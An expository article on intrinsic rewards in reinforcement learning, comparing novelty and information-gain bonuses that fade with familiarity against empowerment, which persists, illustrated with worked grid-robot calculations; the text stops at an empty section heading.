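# Empowerment and other control-based intrinsic rewards that persist in familiar environments

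## Intrinsic rewards and the claim that they are temporary

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Designers usually tie the reward to a task, for example by counting points in a game or metres walked. An intrinsic reward depends instead on the agent's own experience or situation, so the agent can earn it without an assigned task. An agent earns some intrinsic rewards by visiting unfamiliar places or learning something new, and others by having influence over what happens next. The best-known reward for influence is empowerment, which is roughly the amount of information that the agent's actions could carry into its later observations.

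Many researchers regard intrinsic rewards as temporary, useful while the agent is learning about its environment and negligible afterwards. Rewards for influence are hard to reconcile with that view, because an agent's influence doesn't necessarily shrink as its environment becomes familiar.

The idea of intrinsic motivation comes from psychology. In *How can we define intrinsic motivation?*, Oudeyer and Kaplan recount that psychologists in the 1950s tried to explain exploration as a drive like hunger, and that White objected in 1959 that exploring does not relieve a bodily deficit as eating does. They also distinguish "intrinsic" from "internal". A child who studies hard because she dreams of a good job has an internal motive, since nobody is forcing her, but it is extrinsic because studying is a means to the job. For robots, they propose a stricter test, under which a motivation is intrinsic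 if it depends on comparing pieces of information, regardless of what they represent. By this test, a search for surprising events is intrinsically motivated, unlike a search for food.

### A robot on nine cells

In a simple example, a robot moves on a three-by-three grid of cells with a charging dock in one corner. The robot starts in the opposite corner. Its *state* is the cell it occupies. Its *actions* are up, down, left and right, and a move into a wall leaves it where it was. A *policy*, written π(a|s), gives the probability of each action a in each state s. Reaching the dock earns a reward of 1 and ends the run, and every other step earns 0. This is the *task reward*, also called the extrinsic reward.

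A learning algorithm looks for the policy with the highest expected return, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀ is the reward for the first move and r₁ the reward for the second. The *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a robot that takes a shortest route collects its reward on the fourth move, for a return of 0.9³ = 0.729. A robot that wanders and arrives on the tenth move has a return of 0.9⁹, or about 0.387.

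On nine cells even random moves soon find the dock. They fail where rewards are sparse. Aubret, Matignon and Hassas (2019), in *A survey on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning*, give the example of *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player earns nothing before completing a long sequence of particular actions, such as fetching a key. An agent that explores at random never comes across the reward, so it has nothing to learn from. An intrinsic reward gives it something to follow in the meantime. The usual recipe, as in *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025), is a weighted sum:

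r = r(task) + β · r(intrinsic)

The weight β scales the intrinsic reward. One simple intrinsic reward is the novelty bonus 1/N(s), where N(s) is the number of times the agent has visited state s. The bonus is 1 on the first visit to a state, 0.5 on the second and 0.01 on the hundredth.

### Measuring influence in bits

Rewards for influence need a way of measuring it, and most of them borrow one from information theory. *Entropy* is the uncertainty about a variable X, in bits:

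H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

The sum runs over the values x that X can take, each with probability p(x). A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, ten equally likely outcomes have 3.32 bits, and a certainty has none. The *conditional entropy* H(Y|X) is the average uncertainty about Y that remains for someone who knows X. *Mutual information* is the difference that this knowledge makes:

I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

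Now suppose the robot has a button and an unlit lamp beside it, and it tosses a fair coin to decide whether to press the button. X is its choice and Y is the lamp's state a moment later. If the button always turns on the lamp, someone who cannot see the choice has 1 bit of uncertainty about the lamp, and someone who can see it has none, so the mutual information is 1 − 0 = 1 bit. If the button is disconnected, the lamp stays dark whatever the robot does, and the mutual information is 0 − 0 = 0 bits. If the disconnected lamp flickers at random, the mutual information is 1 − 1 = 0 bits, because knowing the robot's choice doesn't help predict the flicker.

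Mutual information depends on the robot's habits as well as on the wiring. A robot that presses nine times in ten sends only 0.47 bits through the working button, and one that always presses sends none. *Channel capacity* takes the habits out by assuming the best possible ones:

C = max I(X;Y), over all distributions p(x)

The working button has a capacity of 1 bit even if the robot never touches it. A loose button that lights the lamp on half of all presses has a capacity of 0.32 bits, which the robot attains by pressing two times in five rather than half the time. Empowerment is a capacity of this kind, with the agent's actions as the input and its later observations as the output. A single move from the centre of the nine-cell floor has a capacity of log₂ 4 = 2 bits, because the four moves lead to four different cells. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (Belikov, 2026) gives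 the same figure for the central cell of a similar grid. A cell in the middle of an edge also has a capacity of 2 bits, since staying put against the wall is a fourth distinct outcome. In a corner, two of the moves leave the robot where it was, so there are only three outcomes and the capacity is log₂ 3, about 1.58 bits.

### Rewards for knowledge and rewards for control

Oudeyer and Kaplan sorted intrinsic motivations into three classes. Knowledge-based motivations compare what the agent expected with what it observed. Competence-based motivations compare the goals an agent sets itself with the results it gets. "Morphological" motivations depend only on relations among current signals, such as how closely several sensor readings vary together. Of these distinctions, later authors mostly kept the one between knowledge and competence.

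Knowledge-based rewards include novelty bonuses, which are larger for rarer events, and prediction-error rewards, which increase with the distance between the predicted observation and the actual one. Another is *information gain*, the fall in the agent's uncertainty about how its environment works after an observation. A closely related reward, learning progress, is based on the fall in prediction error over time. Oudeyer and Kaplan describe a robot that tries to predict the motion of a leaf in the wind and then turns to a white wall. Its prediction error drops sharply although it has learned nothing, so a sensible measure of progress has to compare errors within similar situations.

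The competence family goes back to psychologists who held that people are motivated by the control they have over objects, other people and themselves. Some of its rewards are temporary. One version in Oudeyer and Kaplan's list rewards improvement at a self-chosen goal, so it gives no reward once the agent has mastered the goal. *Intrinsic Motivations Drive Learning of Eye Movements* likewise describes models in which motivation is high when success is unlikely, or while the chance of success is still rising. To judge whether a reward is permanent, it is probably more useful to distinguish rewards for a *change* in what the agent knows or can do from rewards for the *level* of its control.

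In the lamp example, suppose that the robot does not know whether the button works and thinks the two possibilities equally likely, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. It presses the button, and the lamp lights. The information gain is 1 bit for this press and zero for every later press, because the robot has nothing left to find out. The button's capacity, by contrast, is 1 bit both before and after the discovery. The robot's *estimate* of that capacity rises from 0.32 bits before the press, when its predictions matched those for the loose button above, to 1 bit afterward.

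Researchers disagree about how to classify empowerment. Oudeyer and Kaplan classified it as knowledge-based, alongside information gain, and Aubret and colleagues did the same, reasoning that an agent's knowledge can include what it is able to control. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) treats exploration and empowerment as separate types of intrinsic motivation. Grouping empowerment with information gain makes some sense mathematically, since both are mutual informations, but information gain concerns the agent's beliefs about its world, while empowerment concerns the effect of its actions on that world. Empowerment therefore belongs with control when the question is what happens once the agent's beliefs are correct. Below, "control-based reward" means any intrinsic reward for influence over future states or for the options open to the agent.

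### The claim

The strongest form of the claim is that an intrinsic reward is an exploration bonus, which helps early on by drawing the agent to places it would otherwise miss. As the agent learns, the bonus shrinks on its own until only the task reward shapes behaviour. On this view, an intrinsic reward that does not shrink is defective.

The claim that intrinsic rewards are temporary is partly a description of existing methods and partly a standard for good ones. *Adaptive Correlation-Weighted Intrinsic Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that the signals in the curiosity methods it reviews "naturally diminish for familiar states" and so act as an implicit schedule for exploration. In *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025) argue that adding an intrinsic reward changes the problem the agent is solving, and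 that if the addition persists, the trained policy may be wrong for the original task. They therefore call it essential that such rewards help exploration early in training and "naturally fade to zero" once the agent understands its surroundings.

Suppose the robot on the nine-cell floor knows the way to the dock and also earns a bonus for every step it stays in its starting corner. Leaving at once is worth 0.729. Leaving one step later is worth 0.9 × 0.729 = 0.656, so each step of delay loses the robot about 0.073. If the bonus is a fixed 0.2 per step, it always exceeds this loss, and the robot never goes to the dock. If the bonus is 0.2 divided by the number of steps spent in the corner, including the current one, it falls from 0.2 to 0.1 to 0.067. The robot then leaves after two steps, because the third bonus is smaller than the loss.

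A fixed bonus of 0.05 would have done no harm either, since it is less than what the agent loses by waiting. Whether a persistent reward spoils a policy therefore depends on its size relative to the task reward. A designer can also lower the weight β during training, as Caron and colleagues' formula allows. But the claim that intrinsic rewards are temporary is about the reward itself, which may stay just as high when its weight is lowered.

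Aubret and colleagues note that when intrinsic rewards change over time, as fading rewards do, an agent generally cannot find an optimal stationary policy, meaning one fixed rule that stays best throughout. With the corner bonus, for example, the robot should wait on its first two steps and leave on the third, although it is in the same cell each time.

The claim that every intrinsic reward is temporary is easy to refute. Oudeyer and Kaplan include a "familiarity" motivation, C/Er, where C is a constant and Er is the prediction error, so the reward grows as the agent's predictions improve. They also distinguish "adaptive" motivations, for which the interest of a situation changes as the agent develops, from "fixed" ones. A defender could still make the claim true by definition. Aubret and colleagues' survey describes an extrinsic reward as a static function of the environment that does not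 depend on the agent's earlier experience. Taken strictly, that description also fits the capacity of the lamp's button, so the defender could stop counting empowerment as an intrinsic reward. The survey does not do this, and it would change only the label, since the agent would still have a lasting reward unconnected with its task.

The serious version of the claim that intrinsic rewards are temporary is about rewards that researchers use to produce useful behaviour, and empowerment is an awkward case for it. Caron and colleagues list empowerment as an exploration bonus alongside prediction error, model variance and visit counts. They attribute the persistence of some bonuses to noise. If a bonus counts irreducible randomness as something the agent has yet to learn, it keeps sending the agent back to places it already understands. The working lamp has no noise, so if a reward for controlling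 it persists, there is some other reason, and removing noise will not make the reward fade.

Whether empowerment helps exploration is a separate question from whether it lasts as a reward. Aubret, Matignon and Hassas (2023) left it out of their later survey, *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, partly because they knew of no successful use of it for exploration in complex deep reinforcement learning environments. This counts against empowerment as an exploration bonus, but it may simply mean that a reward for control serves a different purpose.

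### Three meanings of "saturate"

Discussions of this subject often say that a reward "saturates", and the word covers at least three situations.

A reward *fades* when it falls towards zero as the agent becomes familiar with its environment. The bonus 1/N(s) fades in every cell that the robot keeps visiting.

A *ceiling* is the highest value a reward can reach per step in a given environment. With four actions and one move, empowerment is at most 2 bits in any cell. A robot that keeps returning to the centre receives 2 bits each time, so its reward stops growing but does not fade. Some rewards have no ceiling. Belikov shows that empowerment can become infinite when actions are continuous and there is no noise. Designers prevent this by limiting the range of the actions and adding noise.

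In the remaining situation, the agent has nothing further to gain by acting because every policy earns the same reward. If the opposite edges of the nine-cell floor are joined, a robot leaving on the right comes back on the left, and every cell has four distinct neighbours and offers 2 bits of empowerment. The reward is at its maximum in every cell, so it gives the robot no reason to prefer one move to another.

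Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, analyse an example that separates these situations. A machine has a display and an alarm, and time steps alternate between the two. At startup the agent permanently chooses one of two modes, Inspection or Play. In Inspection, the agent learns whether the alarm will ever ring, and the display then stays off. In Play, the display keeps responding to the buttons by a rule the agent knows from the start, but the agent does not find out whether the alarm will ever ring.

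A count-based novelty bonus averages zero per step in the long run under every policy, so an agent maximising that average has no reason to prefer either mode. Over any finite run of 64 steps or more, however, the same bonus favours play. Empowerment is 1 bit at each display step in play mode and zero otherwise, so play mode averages half a bit per step for as long as the machine runs. An agent maximising average empowerment therefore always chooses play and gives up the startup answer about the alarm.

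The claim that intrinsic rewards are temporary depends on whether they fade to zero in an environment the agent knows. Ceilings and ties in the reward are relevant evidence only where they change what the agent does.

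## Theory: why rewards for novelty and knowledge usually fade

### Counting visits

Besides the bonus 1/N, *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018) lists 1/√N, which earlier researchers used and which fades more slowly. The error in an average of N independent measurements shrinks roughly as 1/√N, so this bonus tracks how unsure the agent should still be about a place after N visits. The bonus is 1 on the first visit, 0.1 on the hundredth and 0.01 on the ten-thousandth.

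In the total over N visits, each term 1/√k lies between 2(√(k+1) − √k) and 2(√k − √(k−1)). Adding these bounds from k = 1 to N cancels nearly all the square roots, so the total lies between 2√(N+1) − 2 and 2√N. For 10,000 visits it lies between 198 and 200, and direct addition gives about 198.5. The lower bound grows without limit, so the total does too, while the average per visit, about 2/√N, falls to zero.

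An agent that doesn't discount the future could therefore collect any amount of bonus from a single cell by staying long enough. In the alarm environment of Viteri and colleagues, every policy's total count bonus is also infinite. With discounting, however, the value of the bonus fades. Once the agent has visited every state at least N times, no later bonus exceeds 1/√N, so all later bonuses together are worth at most 1/((1 − γ)√N). With γ = 0.9 and N = 10,000, this upper bound is 0.1.

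A bonus that fades more slowly affects behaviour for longer. The robot that lingered in its corner for two steps when the bonus was 0.2/N would linger for seven if it were 0.2/√N, because the seventh bonus (0.076) still exceeds the 0.073 lost by delaying a step, but the eighth (0.071) does not.

Plain counts stop working in large environments, where an agent sees most states at most once and the bonus would stay near 1 indefinitely. The usual substitute is a *pseudo-count*, for which Yuan (2022), in *Intrinsically-Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, gives the formula

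N̂ = p(1 − p′) / (p′ − p)

Here p is the probability that a learned model assigns to a state, and p′ is the probability it would assign after seeing that state once more. If one more sighting raises the probability from 0.10 to 0.11, the pseudo-count N̂ is 8.9 and the bonus 1/√N̂ is 0.34. If it raises the probability only to 0.101, the state is more familiar, with a pseudo-count of 89.9 and a bonus of 0.11. The bonus therefore fades only to the extent that the model learns to treat similar states as similar.

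### Information gain as a limited supply

A count records how often an agent has looked, which is only a rough guide to what it has learned. Information gain measures the learning directly. The agent starts with a list of possible environments and a probability for each. After an observation, it multiplies each probability by how likely that environment made the observation, and rescales the results to add up to 1. The gain is the distance between the old and new probabilities:

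IG = Σ p(new) log₂ [p(new) / p(old)]

Suppose the robot's button is worn and lights the lamp on either three-quarters or one-quarter of presses, and the robot thinks both rates equally likely. It presses once and the lamp lights. The robot's probability for the three-quarters rate rises from 0.5 to 0.75, a gain of 0.189 bits. The expected gain from the second press is lower, at 0.143 bits.

Caron and colleagues define the gain differently, as the entropy of the old beliefs minus the entropy of the new ones. The two definitions can give different values for a single observation. If the second press leaves the lamp dark, the robot returns to even odds, which raises the entropy of its beliefs. Its gain is then −0.189 bits by the entropy definition and +0.208 bits by the formula above. The two definitions give the same average gain over both outcomes.

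In the entropy version, the expected gains add up to the initial entropy minus the expected final entropy, because the intermediate entropies cancel. The robot began with 1 bit of uncertainty, so its expected gains can't total more than 1 bit, however often it presses. The reward must therefore fade, since at most 100 presses can have an expected gain of 0.01 bits or more. The count bonus has no such limit on its total.

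*A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) uses this limit in a far more general setting. Its agent considers every environment that follows a computable probability distribution, with prior probabilities chosen so that the total entropy is finite. The agent plans "expeditions" of every length, each designed to gain as much information as possible, and follows each with probability proportional to its expected gain, up to a cap. Since there is only a finite amount to learn, the probability of exploring goes to zero. Cohen and colleagues prove that the agent's value still approaches the best achievable, provided that the agent does not become ever more farsighted. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) applies the same limit to an agent that explores by following a mentor.

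An agent can keep exploring forever even as its probability of exploring approaches zero. If it explores with probability 1/t at step t, it will explore about 9.8 times on average in its first 10,000 steps, and the expected number keeps growing without limit.

### Continuous unknowns and the convergence proof

The argument from a finite supply fails when the unknown is a continuous quantity, because specifying a real number exactly takes infinitely many bits. Suppose the robot pushes a crate, and each push moves it by a fixed average distance θ plus normally distributed slippage with variance 1. The robot's initial belief about θ is a normal distribution, also with variance 1. By the standard rule for combining normal distributions, the variance of this belief after n pushes is 1/(n+1). Push n provides ½ log₂((n+1)/n) bits of information about θ, and the expected squared error of the robot's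 prediction for that push is 1 + 1/n.

| Push | Count bonus, 1/√N | Information gain, bits | Expected squared prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 100th | 0.1 | 0.0072 | 1.01 |
| 10,000th | 0.01 | 0.000072 | 1.0001 |
| Total over 10,000 pushes | 198.5 | 6.6 | 10,009.8 |

The total information gain now has no upper limit, but it grows only logarithmically, and the gain per push falls faster than the count bonus.

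Caron and colleagues prove a general result of this kind for a model in which the next state is an unknown function f of the current state and action, plus normally distributed noise. The agent has a prior over f and the size of the noise. Their Proposition 3.1 states that the information gain from a further transition converges in probability to zero as the number of observed transitions grows. The proof uses a theorem by Schwartz to show that the agent's beliefs concentrate around the true parameters. A new observation then leaves the beliefs unchanged, so it contributes no information.

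The result requires a prior that gives some probability to models arbitrarily close to the truth, data that can separate the truth from models further away, and true parameters that stay fixed. If the agent's model cannot represent the environment, its beliefs may settle on a wrong answer, and the reward then fades without the agent understanding much. The last step of the proof is also somewhat loose for continuous unknowns, because it subtracts the entropy of a belief concentrated on one point from itself and obtains zero, although that entropy is minus infinity. A direct calculation for the crate shows that the conclusion can still hold.

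By Corollary 3.2, as the information gain goes to zero, the value function for the combined reward converges to the value function for the task reward alone. An agent that was partly pursuing information therefore ends up judging its options by the task alone. The same reasoning applies to a count bonus, provided the agent keeps visiting every state.

How long this takes is the subject of Proposition 3.3. For a certain class of priors (Gaussian processes with a Matérn kernel), the gain fades at the rate

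n^(−1/(2 + d/α))

where n is the number of observations, d is the number of input dimensions, counting both states and actions, and α is the smoothness of the true function. With one state variable and one action variable, d = 2. A function whose output changes at most in proportion to its input has α = 1. The rate is then n^(−1/4), so halving the bound takes 16 times as much data and a tenfold fall takes 10,000 times as much. For a very smooth function the exponent approaches −1/2, like that of the count bonus.

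More dimensions make the fading far slower. The simulated ant in Caron and colleagues' maze experiments has 27 position features and 8 joint torques. With all 35 as inputs and α = 1, a tenfold fall would require 10³⁷ times as much data. This is a worst case over all functions of that smoothness, and it assumes that the agent doesn't choose its observations cleverly. Choosing them well can help. For piecewise constant functions, Caron and colleagues cite an improvement from n^(−1/d) to n^(−1/(d−1)). Even so, a bonus that converges to zero can last for the whole of any practical training run. The ant, which also had a detailed task reward, learned to reach its goal before the bonus disappeared.

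### Whether a bonus ought to fade

Corollary 3.2 answers, at least in the limit, Caron and colleagues' worry that a lasting bonus would spoil the policy for the task. A bonus can also avoid producing a wrong policy without fading. Yuan describes *potential-based shaping*, which gives each state a score φ and adds γφ(s′) − φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. This addition never has to fade, because it leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged. Suppose φ on the nine-cell floor is minus the number of moves to the dock. From the starting corner, the discounted additions over a whole run cancel to leave exactly 4 whichever route the robot takes, so they cannot affect its choice of route. Novelty bonuses don't generally have this form, so the argument for fading is stronger for them. But that argument applies to rewards that alter the ranking of policies, which a persistent reward may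 or may not do.

Fading can also hinder exploration. *Never Give Up* (Puigdomènech Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues, 2020) points out that once a state has lost its novelty, the agent has no incentive to return to it, even if it leads somewhere unexplored. Designers then have to match the speed of learning to the speed at which the bonus vanishes. If it vanishes too early, the agent is left with undirected exploration.

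Psychology offers some support for fading, at least for individual questions. *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have* (Ady, Shariff and colleagues, 2022) argues that machines should stop being curious about a particular thing once they have learned it. It compares this to a reader who finishes a novel and doesn't want to reread it, but goes straight back to the bookshop for another. She is no longer curious about the plot, but she likes the shop more, which is reasonable only as long as it has books she hasn't read.

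### Noise

In the crate example, the expected squared prediction error levels off at 1 however much the robot learns, because the slippage is random. A reward for prediction error therefore persists even after the agent has learned all it can about the environment. Researchers call this the *noisy-TV problem*, after a maze with a television that shows random pictures. An agent rewarded for prediction error finds the television and stays in front of it.

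*AIXIjs* (2017) demonstrates the problem using idealised Bayesian agents in a grid world with a source of random observations next to the starting cell. Two agents that seek improbable observations stay at the source instead of exploring. A third, rewarded for information gain, ignores the source and explores normally, because watching noise does not change its beliefs about the environment. *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) had already shown that this agent doesn't treat noise as information.

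Caron and colleagues compared prediction error, predictive entropy and information gain in Mountain Car, a standard task in which an underpowered car must rock its way out of a valley. They added random disturbances, which were constant in strength in one version and stronger at high speeds and near the valley floor in the other. They trained an ensemble of neural networks to predict the car's motion and used the disagreement among the networks to estimate information gain. For example, if two networks both predict a fair coin toss, the estimated gain is zero because they agree, even though each is uncertain about the outcome. If one is sure of heads and the other of tails, the estimate is 1 bit. When the car was driven at random, disagreement converged towards zero in both versions, while prediction error and predictive entropy levelled off well above zero.

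The difference also affected behaviour. With uneven noise, an agent that planned to maximise expected information gain solved the task within 1,000 steps in 18 of 20 runs, while one that planned to maximise predictive entropy solved it in 8. With constant noise, they solved it in 17 and 10 runs, which suggests that predictive entropy is a poor guide even when noise is the same everywhere.

The problem is not settled outside such small tasks. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* still calls robust exploration near noisy televisions an open problem. It proposes a reward for learning progress, because an agent makes no progress on events it cannot learn to predict. *Gradient-Momentum Coupling* (2026) tests another proxy for learning progress by letting a learner choose among tasks with controlled difficulty and noise.

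Noise can also stop a count-based bonus from fading. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues built a maze in which every piece of wall changes colour at random at each step, so the agent is unlikely ever to see the same image twice, and a method that counts images treats each one as new. To fix this, they trained a network to infer from two successive images which action the agent had taken. Wall colours don't help with this task, so the network learns to ignore them, and counts based on its output can reflect earlier visits to the same place. Whether a novelty bonus fades therefore depends partly on which differences between observations the agent ignores.

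### Bonuses that reset or recover

Some novelty bonuses are designed to persist. The agent in *Never Give Up* remembers the states it meets during an *episode*, meaning one run of the game, and receives roughly 1/√n for a state it has met n times in that episode. It clears this memory when the episode ends. If the nine-cell robot visits every cell once per episode, it earns 9 in its first episode and 9 in its ten-thousandth. If visits were counted across all episodes, it would earn only 0.09 in the ten-thousandth.

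The agent also has a lifelong novelty signal based on random network distillation, in which one network learns to match the output of another whose random weights never change. Its error is larger for unfamiliar images. This signal multiplies the episodic bonus by a factor between 1 and 5. As the game becomes familiar, the factor falls to 1, which leaves the episodic bonus unchanged. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues write that the combined reward "does not vanish over time". They dealt with the bias by training one network to follow several policies, each with a different weight β on the bonus, including one with β = 0 that is trained on the task reward alone. The system was the first to score above zero in the Atari game *Pitfall!* without demonstrations or hand-made features, averaging 8,400 points.

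*A Study of Global and Episodic Bonuses for Exploration in Contextual MDPs* (2023) tracked both kinds of bonus during training. The lifelong bonus, NovelD, decayed substantially. The episodic bonus, E3B, rose as the agent learned to collect it and fell only when the agent began to earn the task reward. It fell because the agent had changed what it was pursuing, since there was still as much episodic novelty to find.

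Both bonuses are still in use. In *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026), agents in a task with a penalty never reached the goal in 20 million steps without a bonus, but reached it within a few thousand steps with one. But raising the bonus's weight from 0.03 to 0.1 made training collapse in both architectures tested.

An episodic bonus fades within each episode, and emptying the memory makes the agent artificially unfamiliar with its surroundings. Someone defending the claim that intrinsic rewards are temporary could cite both facts. But the policy network keeps everything it has learned when the memory is emptied, so the agent can still earn the bonus in a game it has learned thoroughly.

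*Dyna-Q+*, which Sutton proposed in the early 1990s, uses a bonus that grows back without any reset. In a University of Alberta lecture, Machado gives it as κ√τ, where τ is the number of steps since the agent last tried an action in a given state and κ is a small constant. With κ = 0.01, the bonus for an action is 0.1 after 100 steps without being tried and 1 after 10,000. The nine-cell floor has 36 combinations of cell and move. With the dock switched off, the robot can repeat a circuit that uses each combination once, collecting 0.01 × √36 = 0.06 per step for as long as it runs. The bonus therefore does not fade, although no behaviour can raise its long-run average above 0.06 per step.

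Such a bonus is used because an agent's knowledge can go out of date. *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that Sutton tested Dyna-Q+ in two small mazes called Blocking, where a known route closes, and Shortcut, where a shorter one opens. Dyna-Q+ collected more reward than versions of the algorithm without the bonus. In a maze that never changed, the repeated checks would be wasted.

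### Environments that change or never repeat

Information gain can persist if the environment keeps changing. Suppose the crate's average movement θ drifts at random between pushes, with a variance of 0.5 each time. Each push lowers the variance of the robot's estimate of θ from 1 to 0.5, and the drift raises it back to 1. Every push, even the ten-thousandth, therefore yields 0.5 bits about the current value of θ. If the drift has a variance of only 0.01, the gain settles at about 0.07 bits per push.

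This doesn't contradict Cohen and colleagues, whose agent gains information about which environment it is in, including the rules by which that environment changes. If the robot already knows the rule for the drift, further pushes reveal the current value of θ but nothing new about the rule. A reward for information about θ therefore lasts, though someone defending the claim that such rewards fade could reasonably reply that the robot is already familiar with the rule.

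An environment can also be too large for any state to recur. Cohen and colleagues give the example of a chatbot, since a conversation never returns to the same state. A strict count bonus would stay at 1 throughout. Information gain would still fade eventually, because the agent is learning rules that apply across conversations, but this may take far longer than the agent's lifetime.

In theory, then, rewards for rare visits and for reduced uncertainty fall towards zero per step if the environment is fixed, the agent's model can represent it, and the agent keeps its memory and doesn't mistake noise for something to learn. Each proof relies on a quantity that shrinks with experience, such as 1/√N or the agent's remaining uncertainty, and none relies on the reward being intrinsic. The proofs therefore don't extend to a reward based on something that experience doesn't change, such as the capacity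 of a working button.

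## Theory: why empowerment does not fade with familiarity

### From Othello to channel capacity

Empowerment began as a hypothesis about how animals survive. *Empowerment* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2005) pointed out that one wrong action can kill an animal, and that populations are too small for such deaths to guide evolution much. It suggested that animals might instead have a general measure of how good their current situation is. A bacterium does better with more sugar, a chimpanzee with higher status and a person with more money, and each of these brings more options. Players of the board game Othello use a similar measure called mobility, the number of moves available to a player.

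Klyubin and colleagues used channel capacity rather than a count of actions, because two actions can have the same result and one action can have several possible results. They wanted a "local" measure, meaning partly that it should not depend on a long history of experience. They published *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* in 2005. In *Keep Your Options Open* (2008), Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv then worked out how empowerment differs from one state to another, which an agent needs in order to use empowerment as a reward.

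The empowerment of a state s is

E(s) = max over p(a) of I(A; S′ | s) = max over p(a) of [H(S′ | s) − H(S′ | A, s)]

Here A is an action or a sequence of actions, and S′ is the state that follows. The first entropy is high when the agent's choices lead to many different outcomes. The second is high when the outcome is uncertain even if the action is known. A state therefore has high empowerment if the agent can reliably bring about many different outcomes.

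The formula depends on the world only through p(s′|s, a), the probability of each outcome for each action. It has no visit count and no term for the agent's uncertainty about its world. If the environment stays the same, the empowerment E(s) is therefore the same on the first visit and on the ten-thousandth.

The calculation of empowerment also leaves out the agent's habits, which Klyubin and colleagues compare to removing the agent's controller and studying the empty shell. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) stresses that the action probabilities that achieve the channel capacity differ from those an empowerment-driven agent acts on. Such an agent calculates E(s) for the states it might enter and heads for those where E(s) is high.

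Neither knowledge nor empowerment guarantees the other, as *Prediction and Empowerment* (2026) proves with two small constructions. In one, an agent sees a hidden n-bit number at the start and its actions have no effect, so it has perfect knowledge and zero empowerment. In the other, the agent never sees the number but can set m unrelated switches as it likes, which gives it m bits of empowerment. *Empowerment*, a review of the early work by Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), describes empowerment as a complement to curiosity. An agent with high empowerment is in a perfectly satisfactory state by this measure, even if it knows little about its surroundings.

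### Computing the maximum

The usual way to find the maximum is the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, which starts with a guess at the best action probabilities and improves it repeatedly. The first guess is normally that all actions are equally likely. The algorithm then gives each action a score:

d(a) = Σ p(s′|s, a) log₂ [p(s′|s, a) / p(s′|s)]

The sum runs over the possible outcomes s′, and p(s′|s) is the probability of each outcome averaged over all actions at their current probabilities. An action's score d(a) is high if its outcomes are unlike the average outcome. The algorithm multiplies each action's probability by 2 to the power d(a), then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. The average score is the current estimate of the capacity, and the algorithm stops when this estimate barely changes between rounds.

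For the loose button, which lights the lamp on half of all presses, the algorithm starts with a 0.5 probability of pressing, so the lamp lights a quarter of the time. Pressing scores 0.208 bits and not pressing scores 0.415, for an average of 0.311. Not pressing scores higher because its result is certain. The next round lowers the probability of pressing to 0.464 and raises the average to 0.317 bits. Further rounds approach a probability of 0.4 and a capacity of 0.322 bits, where both actions score the same and the probabilities stop changing.

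This works for small problems, but Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026) explain in *Scaling Empowered Agents* that it cannot give exact answers in high-dimensional ones, where an agent would need a model of its world and a separate maximisation for every state. Researchers therefore use neural networks to estimate the answers.

If every action has exactly one outcome, no algorithm is needed. The second entropy is zero, and the first is largest when all reachable states are equally likely, so empowerment is the logarithm of the number of reachable states, as Salge and colleagues show.

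### A large room

Suppose the robot moves to a room much larger than the nine-cell one and gains a fifth action, staying put. Its *horizon*, the number of steps over which influence is measured, is two. It has 5 × 5 = 25 action sequences, but many end in the same cell, as up then right and right then up do. From a cell far from any wall, the robot can reach 13 cells: its own, the four next to it and eight that are two moves away. Its empowerment there is log₂ 13, or 3.70 bits. Next to the middle of a wall it can reach 9 cells (3.17 bits), and in a corner only 6 (2.58 bits).

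A robot rewarded for its empowerment collects about 37,000 bits over 10,000 steps in an open cell. The count bonus for 10,000 visits to one cell adds up to 198.5, and the robot's total information gain over 10,000 pushes of the crate was 6.6 bits. These rewards have different units, so we cannot tell from the totals which would affect behaviour more. But with empowerment, the robot earns the same reward on its last step in the open cell as on its first, which is not true of the count bonus or information gain.

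The maze that Klyubin and colleagues used in 2005 works the same way. It is a ten-by-ten grid with internal walls, and the agent has the same five actions and a horizon of five steps. Empowerment ranges from 3.46 bits (11 reachable cells) to 5.52 bits (46 cells).

Empowerment also depends on what the agent can sense. Klyubin and colleagues put a box in an open grid and varied whether the agent could push it and whether it could see it. For a robot with a two-step horizon standing right beside the box, a fixed box blocks two of the 13 cells it could otherwise reach, leaving 11 (3.46 bits). If the robot can push the box but not see it, it can reach all 13 cells, and its empowerment is 3.70 bits, the same as in an empty grid. If it can also see the box, it can distinguish 16 combinations of its own position and the box's, which gives 4 bits. This value does not fall as the box becomes familiar,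 so a robot rewarded for empowerment would still have a reason to stand near the box after pushing it a thousand times.

### Noise that the agent cannot remove

Suppose the robot has only two actions, left and right, which lead to two different cells, and a slippery floor swaps the outcomes 10% of the time. If the robot chooses left and right equally often, the first entropy is 1 bit. Someone who knows the choice still has 0.47 bits of uncertainty about where the robot ends up, so the empowerment is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. Without slipping, it would be 1 bit.

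Empowerment stays at 0.53 however precisely the robot learns the 10% rate. A reward for prediction error would also persist here, but it would increase with noise. If the floor swapped the outcomes half the time, prediction error would be at its highest, and empowerment would be zero because the robot's choice would make no difference.

### When a task pays somewhere else

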